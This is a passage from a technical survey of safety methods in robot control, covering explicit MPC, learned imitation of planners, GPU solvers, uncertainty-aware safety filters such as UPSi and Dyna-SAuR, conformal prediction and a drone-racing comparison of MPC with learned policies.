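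Contacts cause the same problem. If each of a robot's four feet can be on or off the ground at each of 20 steps, there are 2⁸⁰ contact patterns, about as many as the drone's grid has cells. The motion also changes abruptly when a foot lands, so derivatives from just before the impact predict the motion after it poorly. Engineers often fix the sequence of footsteps before solving, model the hard contact as slightly springy, or use a sampling planner. A trained network selects on or off without any search, but it has to learn the right choice during training.

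### Storing the solution of a linear problem

If the model and limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, a designer can compute exactly the MPC policy for all states, without a grid. This is called explicit MPC.

This works because, once we know which limits the best plan touches, the optimality conditions become linear equations, and the action that solves them is an affine function of the state, a = Kx + k. The formula is valid as long as the plan meets the other limits and no multiplier is negative. The states where this holds form a region with flat sides, so the whole policy is piecewise affine, with one formula per region. In operation, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates that region's formula. The policy in the one-variable example from the section on MPC had three pieces: −3x/5 in the middle and the largest allowed action on either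 side.

The number of regions can be very large. A plan with 40 limits has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of limits that it might touch. Most of them never occur. If the 40 limits are upper and lower bounds on 20 planned actions, no action can be at both of its bounds at once, which leaves 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Many of these are not optimal for any state. In the one-variable example, the two planned actions have four bounds, which give 16 combinations, but only five occur. Neither action is at a bound, only the first is, or both are, and each of the last two cases can happen in either direction.

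Even so, the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, point out that memory use and the search for the right region then become a problem. The drone controller of Wikner and colleagues has about 1.2 million regions, so an explicit version would need up to that many formulas. Explicit MPC is therefore best suited to small linear problems.

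### A simple model with a complicated policy

In explicit MPC, the limits divide the policy into pieces. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) proves that a policy can have exponentially many pieces even in a task with one state variable, two actions and no safety limits.

In their construction, the state s is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With a discount factor γ, rewards more than about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. The two actions lead to

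- action 0: s′ = 2s mod 1,
- action 1: s′ = 2s + 2⁻ᴴ mod 1,

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent earns 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and pays a small fee for action 1.

The task is easier to understand with the state s written in binary. Doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left and drops the first. The agent earns a reward when the first digit is 1, so the goal is to bring as many ones as possible to that position. Action 1 adds 1 to digit H of the next state, which was digit H + 1 of the current state. If that digit is 0, the action turns it into a 1, which earns a reward H steps later. If it is already 1, the action turns it into a 0. The best policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

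That rule is short, but as a function of s it alternates between actions 0 and 1 over 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. With H = 4 it has 32 pieces, and the agent should take action 1 at s = 0.27, action 0 at 0.30 and action 1 again at 0.32. With γ = 0.99, H is 100 and the policy has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy earning at least 92% of the best reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network of fixed depth would need exponentially many units to represent it. By their formula for the best reward, even an agent that always takes action 0 still earns about 74% of it when H is 100.

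A planner needs only the dynamics, which have at most three linear pieces per action. If it looks k steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that, an estimate with 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is enough for optimal behaviour, so each extra step halves the number of pieces. But trying every sequence of k actions takes 2ᵏ times as long. The product of these two numbers is always 2ᴴ⁺¹, so exhaustive planning saves memory only by taking proportionally more time. Dong and colleagues suggest tree search or the cross-entropy method as faster approximations.

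The construction also requires an unrealistically precise measurement. To read digit 101, the agent must know its state to within about 4 × 10⁻³¹. With an ordinary sensor, a planner could only guess the digit, as a network would. In a real machine, feedback usually shrinks small differences in state instead of doubling them at every step.

Dong and colleagues next looked at random tasks with one state variable, a horizon of ten steps and dynamics with at most four pieces. Of 1,000 fully random tasks, 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When they generated the dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% had a best policy with more than 1,000 pieces. On one task whose best policy had 765 pieces, a standard value-learning method failed to get close to the best reward, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model brought it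 close. A network of that size could represent the policy's 765 pieces, but the method used it to learn the value function, which had about 40,000.

In simulation, four steps of planning considerably improved the results for a humanoid robot and, with one learning method, beat the best earlier results. Planning had little effect in simpler tasks. Dong and colleagues also tested a humanoid with varying goals, a hand that turns a cube and a robot arm. Planning reduced the experience needed in these tasks, but it brought no further gain once the network had trained for long enough, and a large enough network matched the best known performance without planning. The theorem shows that planning can be necessary in principle, but there is little evidence that ordinary robot tasks require it.

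### Networks that imitate a planner

A network has to be accurate only in the states that the agent visits, so it doesn't have to reproduce every piece of a policy, and the designer trains it only once. The impact wrench of Benazet and colleagues is a good test of this reply.

In the wrench, a spring-loaded hammer strikes up to 40 times a second. If it rebounds too far, it hits the end of its groove, which wears out the tool and sends harmful vibrations into the operator's hands. The controller sets the motor torque every millisecond. Its model has only four state variables and one action. Benazet and colleagues solved a 30-step planning problem for 1.5 million situations, then trained a network with five hidden layers of 50 units to reproduce the resulting torques.

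On a desktop processor, exact MPC took 115.9 milliseconds on average and 326 at worst, far too slow for the 1-millisecond cycle. The network took 0.24 milliseconds on average and 1.64 at worst, so it also overran occasionally in this test, although it ran at the full 1,000 cycles a second on the test rig's embedded processor. If the training problems took the average time, solving them all would have occupied one processor for about two days, to cover as many decisions as the wrench makes in 25 minutes of use.

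Over 40 simulated impacts, both exact MPC and the network kept the hammer within its groove, while a conventional speed controller repeatedly let it go too far. The hardware test is less informative about safety because the resistance was moderate and even the speed controller stayed within the limit. The network kept the angle between the hammer and its drive shaft at impact closer to the target, but with a steady error, probably because the model was slightly wrong.

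The 490-fold difference in speed depends partly on the solver. Benazet and colleagues used IPOPT, a general-purpose program, and a solver built for the task can be much faster. *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) reports solve times in a real flight that averaged 0.31 milliseconds and reached at most 3.78, within a 20-millisecond cycle. That maximum would be too slow for the wrench, but many machines don't need a decision every millisecond.

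### What can be proved about an imitation

If the network's action never differs from the planner's by more than a known amount, the designer can treat the difference as a disturbance and tighten the limits. Suppose a network imitates the braking car's planner to within 0.1 m/s². The planner must then use a braking limit of 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, and at 10 m/s the car needs 10.2 m to stop instead of 10. Proving such a bound for every state is hard, because tests cover only a sample of states.

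Benazet and colleagues settled for a statistical statement. They ran the network in 35,000 simulated trajectories and compared its output with exact MPC at every step. In 97.99% of them, the difference always stayed below 2% of the output's range. With p independent tests, the true success rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least the measured rate minus

√(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

At 99% confidence this margin is 0.87 percentage points, so the network imitates the planner this closely in at least 97.1% of trajectories from the same distribution.

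This guarantee covers how closely the policy imitates the planner, which is not quite the same as safety. Even a tiny deviation can break a limit if the planner was already at that limit, while a large one may be harmless. The planner's state limits were soft, and its model left out the impacts because nobody can predict how strongly the hammer will bounce. The formula is also poorly suited to rare failures, since proving a 99.99% success rate with it would take about 265 million faultless trajectories. A test designed for zero failures would need only about 46,000.

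Checking the network's output at run time can give a stronger guarantee. If the network returns a whole plan instead of one action, the controller can check it as it would check a plan from a solver that stopped early, and use the previous plan, shifted by one step, if the new one fails. Recursive feasibility then holds under the same assumptions as for MPC, and the network's errors affect only performance. The check requires one simulation instead of an optimisation.

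Without such a check, the guarantee depends on the quality of the training. *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to replace the optimisation in a safety filter. The network takes the proposed action and returns a corrected one, which takes little computation even for a robot with many joints. The filter's safety property holds only up to the network's learning errors.

### Using the solver before deployment

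Other methods use the solver to find the safe actions and let the learner choose among them. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025), the agent controls a flap on a flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. For each training state and gust, MPC computes the lowest and highest safe flap commands, and the learner may choose any command in between. This is safe only if a larger command always pushes each state variable in the same direction. The states that result from intermediate commands then lie between two states known to be safe.

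In operation there is no solver. The controller takes a weighted average of the commands stored for nearby training states. It then checks each neighbour, whose stored command ū led from the state x̄ to a safe next state. The present next state can differ from that one by at most

(1 + T·Lₓ)·|x − x̄| + T·Lᵤ·|u − ū|,

where T is the time step and Lₓ and Lᵤ, the Lipschitz constants, limit how strongly the dynamics react to a change of state or command. For example, let T = 0.01, Lₓ = 2 and Lᵤ = 1. If the states differ by 0.05 and the commands by 0.5, the next states differ by at most 0.056. The controller may use the command if the stored next state was at least that far from the edge of the safe set.

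The check takes little computation, but it covers only the next step, so it keeps the wing safe indefinitely only if the stored safe set is invariant. Kostelac and colleagues estimate the constants by perturbing the dynamics slightly, which can miss the worst case and requires a model during operation. If the check fails, the controller applies a cautious default command or retrains, but retraining is hardly possible in a 1-millisecond cycle. The method also needs training states close to wherever the system may go. With 20 values per variable, the wing's five state variables make 3.2 million states, but the drone's 12 would make 4 × 10¹⁵.

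In 1,000 simulated runs, the combined controller limited the wing's vertical displacement to 6.9 mm on average, compared with 8.0 mm for MPC and 8.1 mm for reinforcement learning alone. MPC was slightly quicker to restore the angle of attack after the turbulence. Kostelac and colleagues didn't compare run times, so these results don't show which controller needs less computation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) uses MPC to compute the whole set of safe state-action pairs before training starts. During and after training, a filter moves any unsafe proposal into this set. The method explored safely and learned stably on a real laboratory machine with one degree of freedom. Such a small system suits the method because the set covers only an angle, a speed and one action. A grid with 100 points per variable would have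 a million entries, and at 1 millisecond per planning problem a computer could fill it in 17 minutes. The same grid for the drone, which has 12 state variables and four actions, would have 10³² entries.

Another option is to do only part of the solver's work in advance. *μMPC* (2026) represents the nonlinear dynamics by an approximately linear model with more variables. The computer can do the slow matrix calculations for such a model beforehand, so at run time it only has to multiply matrices and make simple corrections to enforce the limits. The controller still computes a new plan for each state, so the designer doesn't need to cover all states in advance.

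### Solvers on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) have made large planning problems much faster to solve. A traditional solver works through the planning horizon one step at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's thousands of cores idle. *CUDAMPC* (Akbari and Greeff, 2026) instead divides the horizon into blocks, solves them in parallel and repeatedly reconciles the states where neighbouring blocks meet.

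On a laptop GPU, CUDAMPC planned 100 steps for a swarm of ten robots, with 40 state variables in total and a constraint against every possible collision. This took 28 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond control cycle. Two established solvers running on the laptop's CPU needed 3.5 and 4.5 seconds. Another GPU solver was as fast as CUDAMPC, but it used penalties instead of collision constraints. The robots collided when the penalties were small, and blocked each other and stopped when they were large.

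A faster solver doesn't always improve control. On a simple pendulum, CUDAMPC planned 1,000 steps ahead but tracked its target slightly worse than an ordinary solver planning 100 steps ahead. Akbari and Greeff suspect that the ordinary solver's more accurate solutions mattered more than the longer horizon. The GPU's speed advantage is also small for short plans. It was less than twofold for the pendulum with 50 steps.

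Fang and Chou used a GPU for a form of tube MPC that optimises the correction rule along with the plan. Their method took about 20 milliseconds on average for a quadruped with 61 state variables and a humanoid with 75. The quadruped also walked through real obstacles without touching them. For a simulated car, they compared their solver with the best earlier method:

| Horizon in steps | Earlier method | GPU method |
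|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ms | 9 ms |
| 100 | 630 ms | 27 ms |
| 1,000 | 189 s | 0.8 s |

In theory, the GPU method's computation time grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, but that assumes enough cores to do everything in parallel. The measured time rose about thirtyfold when the horizon grew from 100 to 1,000 steps. To save time on the robots, the solver does only one round of linear approximation per control step, and the tube doesn't formally account for the resulting error. The disturbance margin is therefore weaker than a proof for the true nonlinear robot.

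Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control via GPU-native Sequential Convex Programming*, solved batches of planning problems on a GPU 4.1 times as fast as a parallel method on an ordinary processor, and with 51% less energy, which matters for a machine that runs on batteries. But in *Scaling Nonlinear Optimization* (2026), one GPU solved drone planning problems at 31% to 70% of the rate of a 64-core processor running 64 copies of IPOPT. Solving many problems at once is of little use to a single drone in flight, but it can produce training examples for a network that imitates the planner.

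## Whether the guarantee survives a learned model

Online planning guarantees safety only if the model is exact, or wrong by no more than a known amount. A model learned from data doesn't automatically meet either condition.

Suppose the planner's model has the car braking at 5 m/s² when the brakes deliver only 4. At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10. If the planner allows this speed 11 m from a wall, the car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even if it brakes fully from there. Replanning doesn't reveal the mistake in time. The solver keeps finding feasible plans while the car travels the next 5 m, and first reports an infeasible problem 6 m from the wall, when the car is moving at 7.7 m/s and needs 7.5 m to stop.

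The safe alternative is to plan for the weakest brakes the car could have.

| Weakest braking assumed | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Highest speed allowed 10 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | 6.3 m/s |

If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but the designer can rule out only values below 2, the car has to keep 15 m more distance than it needs. If measurements allow the designer to rule out everything below 4, the excess falls to 2.5 m. Learning therefore allows smaller margins, but only if the designer knows how far to trust the learned model.

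Model errors also build up over a plan. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a standard bound. If every step adds an error of at most e, and the dynamics multiply an existing error by at most L, then after h steps the real state differs from the planned one by at most

e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

With e = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. A model that looks accurate one step ahead can therefore be useless 50 steps ahead. The correction rule in tube MPC helps because it lowers L.

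### How a planner finds the model's errors

Even random errors in a model don't cancel out, because the solver picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost, which is likely to be one whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average about 10, but the lowest is about 7.5. With 10,000 plans, the lowest is about 6.1.

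The same selection can lead the solver to violate a constraint, because it searches for plans that look safe under the model. Suppose every available plan would break a limit by 0.5 m, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Any one plan has a 0.6% chance of looking safe, but among 1,000 plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks safe is 99.8%.

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misjudges and using them to achieve high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. A policy trained inside a learned model is therefore just as exposed to the model's errors as a planner is. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that small local errors can become important when planning repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back into it. The textbook *Principles of Robot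 Autonomy* (2026) warns that model errors are particularly harmful inside an optimisation.

The phrase became established only after two papers from 2018 and 2019, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The problem is older and not confined to machine learning. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that policy rules derived from an estimated model of the economy can fail when people adapt to the policy. In reinforcement learning, the model's errors are worst where data are scarce. An agent that learns inside a model doesn't get the correction that acting in the real world would soon provide when a trick doesn't work.

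Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated two-link pendulum swing-up task and found only small differences in 30 test episodes. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step helped. This is encouraging for performance, but the comparison covers only one task and doesn't measure safety. With a hard constraint, replanning helps only if the agent can still recover once the error becomes visible.

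### Noise and missing data

A learned model can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different responses. Suppose the car's braking varies by about 0.5 m/s² from one stop to the next because the road surface is uneven. After 100 test stops, the engineers know the average braking to within about 0.05 m/s², but individual stops still vary by about 0.5 m/s². This noise, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data they collect. On an icy road where the car has never driven, the engineers don't yet know the average. This is epistemic uncertainty, which a few test stops would reduce.

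A planner has to leave a margin for noise. Where data are missing, it can leave a larger margin, stay away or collect data. Many methods discourage the agent from entering these regions. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two well-known examples from 2020. MOPO subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty from the reward, and MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions. However, a high enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty.

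### Gaussian process models

A firmer approach is to calculate every state the agent might reach, given the uncertainty left by the data, and require all of them to be safe. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from them.

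Their planner starts with a rough physical model and learns its error g. If g is smooth enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|g(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β·σ(s, a)

for all states and actions at once. The factor β depends on δ, the amount of data and an assumed limit on how irregular g can be.

The planner starts from the current state, which is a single point. For each planned action, it calculates an ellipsoid that contains every possible next state, allowing for model uncertainty and for the error from approximating the physical model by a linear one. It then applies the next action to the whole ellipsoid. All the ellipsoids must lie within the limits, and the last must lie in a known safe region. If the solver finds no new plan, the agent follows the old one and then switches to a backup controller.

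Koller and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated pendulum that it had to keep from falling over, starting with 25 measurements collected by the backup controller. Exploration was most informative with four-step plans. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often so large that the planner became too cautious. The experiments departed from the theory because the researchers considered the theoretical β too conservative and used a fixed value of 2.

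Prajapat and colleagues have since extended this approach. Their planner keeps the set of all dynamics functions that are consistent with the data so far. A plan must be safe, and return to a known safe set, under every one of these functions. The planner looks for such plans that could lead somewhere informative. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that after a finite time it performs almost as well, over the planning horizon, as if it had known the dynamics.

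In simulations of a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six, the method's accumulated tracking error was about a tenth that of two simpler approaches. Computing one sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time control. The planner achieves this speed by checking a finite sample of functions instead of the whole set.

The theorem requires a known bound on the noise, which may be conservative, and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are, which nobody can read directly from the data. The agent also can't discover a safe way of driving if doing so requires trying behaviour that might be unsafe.

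Gaussian processes also scale poorly to large data sets. The standard calculation solves a linear system with one row per measurement, so ten times as much data takes roughly a thousand times as much computation. Neural networks scale much better, but a single network does not reliably indicate where it lacks data.

### UPSi: a filter for neural network models

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. Their filter, UPSi, uses an ensemble of five networks trained on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and how much noise to expect. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful and usually differ elsewhere.

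For each state variable, UPSi calculates a certainty score

G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions).

Suppose the noise in the car's speed has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. If the networks predict 9.49, 9.50, 9.50, 9.50 and 9.51 m/s for the next step, G is 0.91. If they predict 9.40, 9.45, 9.50, 9.55 and 9.60, G is 0.07. UPSi treats the model as reliable for a state and action if the average of G over all state variables exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. These states and actions form the trusted set, which Frauenknecht and colleagues call the certain set.

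Averaging can hide a poor score on one variable. In a task with 12 state variables, 11 perfect scores and one score of zero average 0.92, so the model would pass even though the networks disagree completely about that variable.

UPSi works like the original predictive filter, with an explicit constraint that keeps the whole plan inside the trusted set. This prevents the solver from using plans that look good only because they enter regions where the model has too little data. Unlike a penalty, the constraint holds however high the predicted reward is.

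UPSi also surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid. With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval around the prediction, and its half-width w grows from one step to the next according to

w′ = |F|·w + √ε·σ + e.

F is the factor by which the dynamics and any feedback multiply an existing deviation. The noise has standard deviation σ and never exceeds σ√ε. The term e, which grows with w, bounds the error from using a linear approximation of the dynamics. Every ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last must lie in the terminal set.

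During training, UPSi enlarges the terminal set after each episode by adding the ellipsoids along its verified plans. A solver can't easily handle the resulting irregular shape, so in practice the researchers collect the starting points of successful plans, remove outliers and fit a convex shape around the rest. That shape may include states that no plan has verified. For example, if safe points lie on both sides of an obstacle, a convex shape around them also contains the obstacle.

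### What the proof assumes

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the agent can reach, provided that

- the noise has a known bound,
- the networks never underestimate the noise inside the trusted set,
- their combined prediction has no systematic error there,
- the dynamics, the noise level and the certainty score change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.

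To show that the filter's problem stays solvable, they also assume that

- a safe controller exists at the start, and its data are enough to make the model trustworthy throughout its terminal set,
- with more data, the noise estimates only improve and the trusted set never shrinks,
- the terminal controller keeps the ellipsoids in the terminal set below a fixed size,
- when the filter replans, the new ellipsoids are no larger than the old ones were for the same moments.

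The assumption of no systematic error is the hardest to accept for an agent that must never break a limit. Five similar networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the wrong prediction look reliable. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the assumption typically holds if the networks are large enough.

They tested the ellipsoids on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. After training the networks on 30,000 runs, they calculated the ellipsoids for one starting state and simulated the real system 100,000 times. The simulated trajectories stayed inside the ellipsoids throughout, which is good evidence that the geometry is right. However, they supplied the noise bound and smoothness limits, which are often unknown in practice, and assumed that the model was inside its trusted set.

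### UPSi in training

The researchers then used UPSi while a policy learned three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds per task. A pendulum had to swing up without entering a forbidden sector, a cart had to move 1 m without dropping its pole, and a drone had to climb 0.5 m without tilting more than 10 degrees. They compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses a neural network ensemble but doesn't keep its plans inside a trusted set.

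| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps without a feasible plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a feasible plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Solving time, UPSi (range across seeds) | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
| Share of the predicted distribution inside UPSi's ellipsoids | 70% | 95% | 40% |

The policies trained with UPSi performed about as well as those trained without a filter. They broke the limits less often than those trained with XMPSC, and the difference was larger on Cartpole and Drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the difference grows because model exploitation becomes a bigger problem as the number of variables increases.

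The version they tested doesn't have the formal guarantee, as they acknowledge. It leaves out the feedback correction and the term e, and it checks only the centre of each ellipsoid against the trusted set. It also assumes that noise at different steps partly cancels out, so it adds variances instead of widths. With F = 1, σ = 0.02 and √ε = 3, the half-width after nine steps is 0.54 by the rigorous formula (with e = 0) but only 0.18 by the simplified one. On the drone, the ellipsoids were so small that they left out 60% of the predicted distribution.

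The tested version also softens the constraints. If the solver keeps failing until the last valid plan runs out, the agent carries out the policy's proposed action unfiltered, so it loses the filter's protection when it may need it most.

UPSi is also limited by its speed. It could run about 25 times a second on the pendulum, but it needs ten seconds to compute each drone command, which is too slow for a real drone. For neural network models, the proof therefore applies to a filter that is hard to build and run. The simpler filter supported by the experiments has no proof.

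### Dyna-SAuR: learning the filter

If solving the trajectory problem at every step takes too long, a network can learn the filter in advance. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, also uses a network ensemble with a trusted set, but it doesn't plan during operation.

For each state s, the filter network chooses a direction w and a threshold b, and the agent may use only actions that satisfy

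w·a ≥ b.

For the braking car, the rule could be "brake at 3 m/s² or more". If the policy proposes an action that breaks the rule, the agent takes the nearest action that satisfies it. A rule of this form is quick to apply, but it can't allow an agent to pass an obstacle on the left or the right while forbidding the middle.

Training repeats four steps.

1. The ensemble learns the dynamics from all the data so far.
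2. The filter network learns inside the model. It earns 1 for every step on which the agent stays safe and inside the trusted set, and receives a penalty of 100 if the agent leaves either. A small extra penalty discourages unnecessary restrictions.
3. The policy learns with the filter in place, both in the model and in the real environment.
4. The new data enlarge the trusted set, which allows a less restrictive filter in the next round.

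The filter thus learns to treat entering unknown regions as being as bad as a crash. Eisele and colleagues tested whether this is justified on a version of CartPole in which the cart must quickly reach a goal near the end of its track. In two slices through the state space, every sampled state and action in the trusted set had a prediction error below 0.01. The model was also accurate in a much larger region, so the trusted set was conservative.

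Over ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed on this task and achieved the highest return of the safe learning methods. On a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six actions, its return was similar to that of a Lagrangian method. On both tasks, it had at most a hundredth as many failures during training as any of the three methods it was compared with. A model-based method without safety measures earned higher returns.

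Dyna-SAuR extends to systems that UPSi would handle very slowly, but nothing guarantees that its filter network has learned the right rule in every state. The two methods faced different tasks and baselines, so their results don't show which is safer. Exploration remained limited on the walker, where the return soon stopped improving. The failure counts leave out the data that Dyna-SAuR needed before it could train its first filter.

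### Where the first safe data come from

Eisele and colleagues collected these first data, 30,000 steps on CartPole and 4 million on the walker, without safety constraints. They used a stabilising controller for CartPole and a partly trained policy for the walker. On CartPole they also added noise to the controller's actions and replaced every second action with a random one. They note that logged data from any other controller would work too. But on a real machine, someone would have to collect those logs safely, with enough variety to show what unusual actions do.

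Koller and colleagues avoid unsafe data collection by assuming a backup controller that works even when the model is poor. UPSi makes a similar assumption. Prajapat and colleagues start their agent in a known safe set and, for their performance result, also assume that the dynamics in that set are already known to within a small tolerance. All three methods start with a small safe region and expand it, rather than learning to be safe from nothing.

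For the car, engineers could begin on an empty runway at 2 m/s. Even brakes that deliver only 1 m/s² would stop it within 2 m. They could then use the measurements from each test to justify a slightly higher speed in the next. This works because the low-speed tests are safe under almost any plausible model. A drone has no equally safe way to begin, since it can't hover without a reasonably good controller.

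### Confidence over a long run

A model's confidence level, like a chance constraint for each step, can be misleading if it applies to single steps. If each step is safe with a probability of 99.9%, the probability that 1,000 independent steps are all safe is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At ten steps per second, that run lasts 100 seconds. To reach 99% over the same run, each step would have to be safe with a probability of 99.999%.

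A per-step probability alone is almost no guide to the safety of a 1,000-step run, which also depends on how failures at different steps are related. If each step is safe with a probability of 99.9%, the probability that the whole run is safe could be as high as 99.9%, if a single fault causes all the failures, or as low as zero, if no two failures ever occur in the same run.

The Gaussian process methods avoid this problem with a single guarantee about the whole model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within the confidence bounds everywhere. If they do, and the noise stays within its bound, every plan the method approves is safe. The risk therefore doesn't add up over steps, and the same δ applies however long the agent runs.

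This argument works for missing knowledge of the dynamics, which stay the same throughout the run, but not for noise, which differs at every step. If the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, a disturbance large enough to break the guarantee will eventually occur. Eisele and colleagues therefore define safety over a finite horizon. A guarantee for an unlimited run needs a hard bound on the noise, which measurements alone can't supply.

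### What conformal prediction can add

Conformal prediction is a way to calculate an error bound without assuming that the model is smooth or free of systematic error. The designer sets aside n new runs that played no part in training and records the model's largest prediction error in each. To cover a new run with probability 1 − α, the designer sorts these errors and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

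With 99 runs and α = 1%, k is 99, so the bound is the largest error observed. The largest error in the next run has at least a 99% probability of staying within this bound. Each recorded error is the largest in its run, so the guarantee covers the whole run without multiplying per-step probabilities. A planner can then tighten its limits by the bound. For a probability of 99.9%, the designer needs at least 999 runs.

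The method works for any network, but the new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A planner easily violates this condition. If the engineers calibrated the model with a cautious driver who never braked harder than 2 m/s², the bound doesn't cover emergency stops. Even using the bound changes how the agent drives, and the solver may then steer toward states where the model is less accurate than it was in calibration. New calibration runs with the finished controller would help, as long as nobody changes the controller afterwards.

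The probability is also an average over all runs. If 5% of trips take place on wet roads, a bound that holds on every dry trip but only 80% of wet ones still holds on 99% of all trips. Conformal prediction can therefore justify a chance constraint for conditions like those tested, but not a hard constraint.

### Training on many versions of the machine

A learned policy has the same problem when its simulator is wrong. The usual response is domain randomisation. Before each training run, the simulator samples new values for quantities such as mass, friction and sensor delay, so the policy has to work for many versions of the machine. This also makes it harder for the policy to exploit the simulator's errors, because a trick that relies on an error in one version fails in the others.

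Suppose domain randomisation varies the simulated car's braking evenly between 4 and 6 m/s². If the policy can't tell which brakes the car has, then at 10 m/s it must start braking 12.5 m from the wall to be safe in every version, just as a planner that assumes the worst case would. Training on average reward may not produce that policy, because the training objective determines how much the rare cars with weak brakes count. If the designer allows crashes on 5% of runs, the policy can wait until 12.2 m and crash whenever the brakes deliver less than 4.1 m/s².

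A policy with memory does not always have to assume the worst case. If a light touch is enough to reveal weak brakes, the policy can test them early and adjust its distance. A planner can do the same by updating its model, but it needs an explicit rule for when the evidence is strong enough to reduce the margin. The policy learns such a rule during training, without a proof that the rule is correct.

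Random sampling is also poor at finding rare combinations. If a crash occurs only when ten independent quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, one training run in ten billion will produce it. A robust planner that allows for the full range of each quantity covers that combination from the start, although the resulting margin may be so large that no plan is feasible. Domain randomisation, however, works with camera images and foot contacts, for which it may be impossible to calculate a useful ellipsoid.

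Both approaches need an assumed range that includes the machine's real behavior. If the brakes overheat and deliver only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking at 12.5 m hits the wall at 5 m/s, whether a planner or a network chose the distance. A monitor that compares predicted and measured speeds could detect the fault within the first few tenths of a second, but the car would already be too close to the wall, because it needs 16.7 m to stop at 3 m/s².

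## What direct comparisons have found

Drone racing is a demanding test of both approaches, because a quadrotor must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible and a small mistake can cause a crash. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared three controllers in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*.

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. The reference fixes where the drone should be at every moment.
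- Contouring control uses MPC to get as far as possible along a given path while staying close to it, so it can choose its own timing.
- The learned policy is a network with two layers of 256 units. At each training step it earns the distance by which the drone came closer to the next gate, minus a small charge for fast rotation. A crash costs 10 points.

All three relied on the same simple drone model. The researchers tested them in a simulator using that model, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamic forces, and on a real drone. The simulated tests used 50 random starting positions and a 40-millisecond delay, and the simple simulator also randomly varied thrust and drag. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

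| | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

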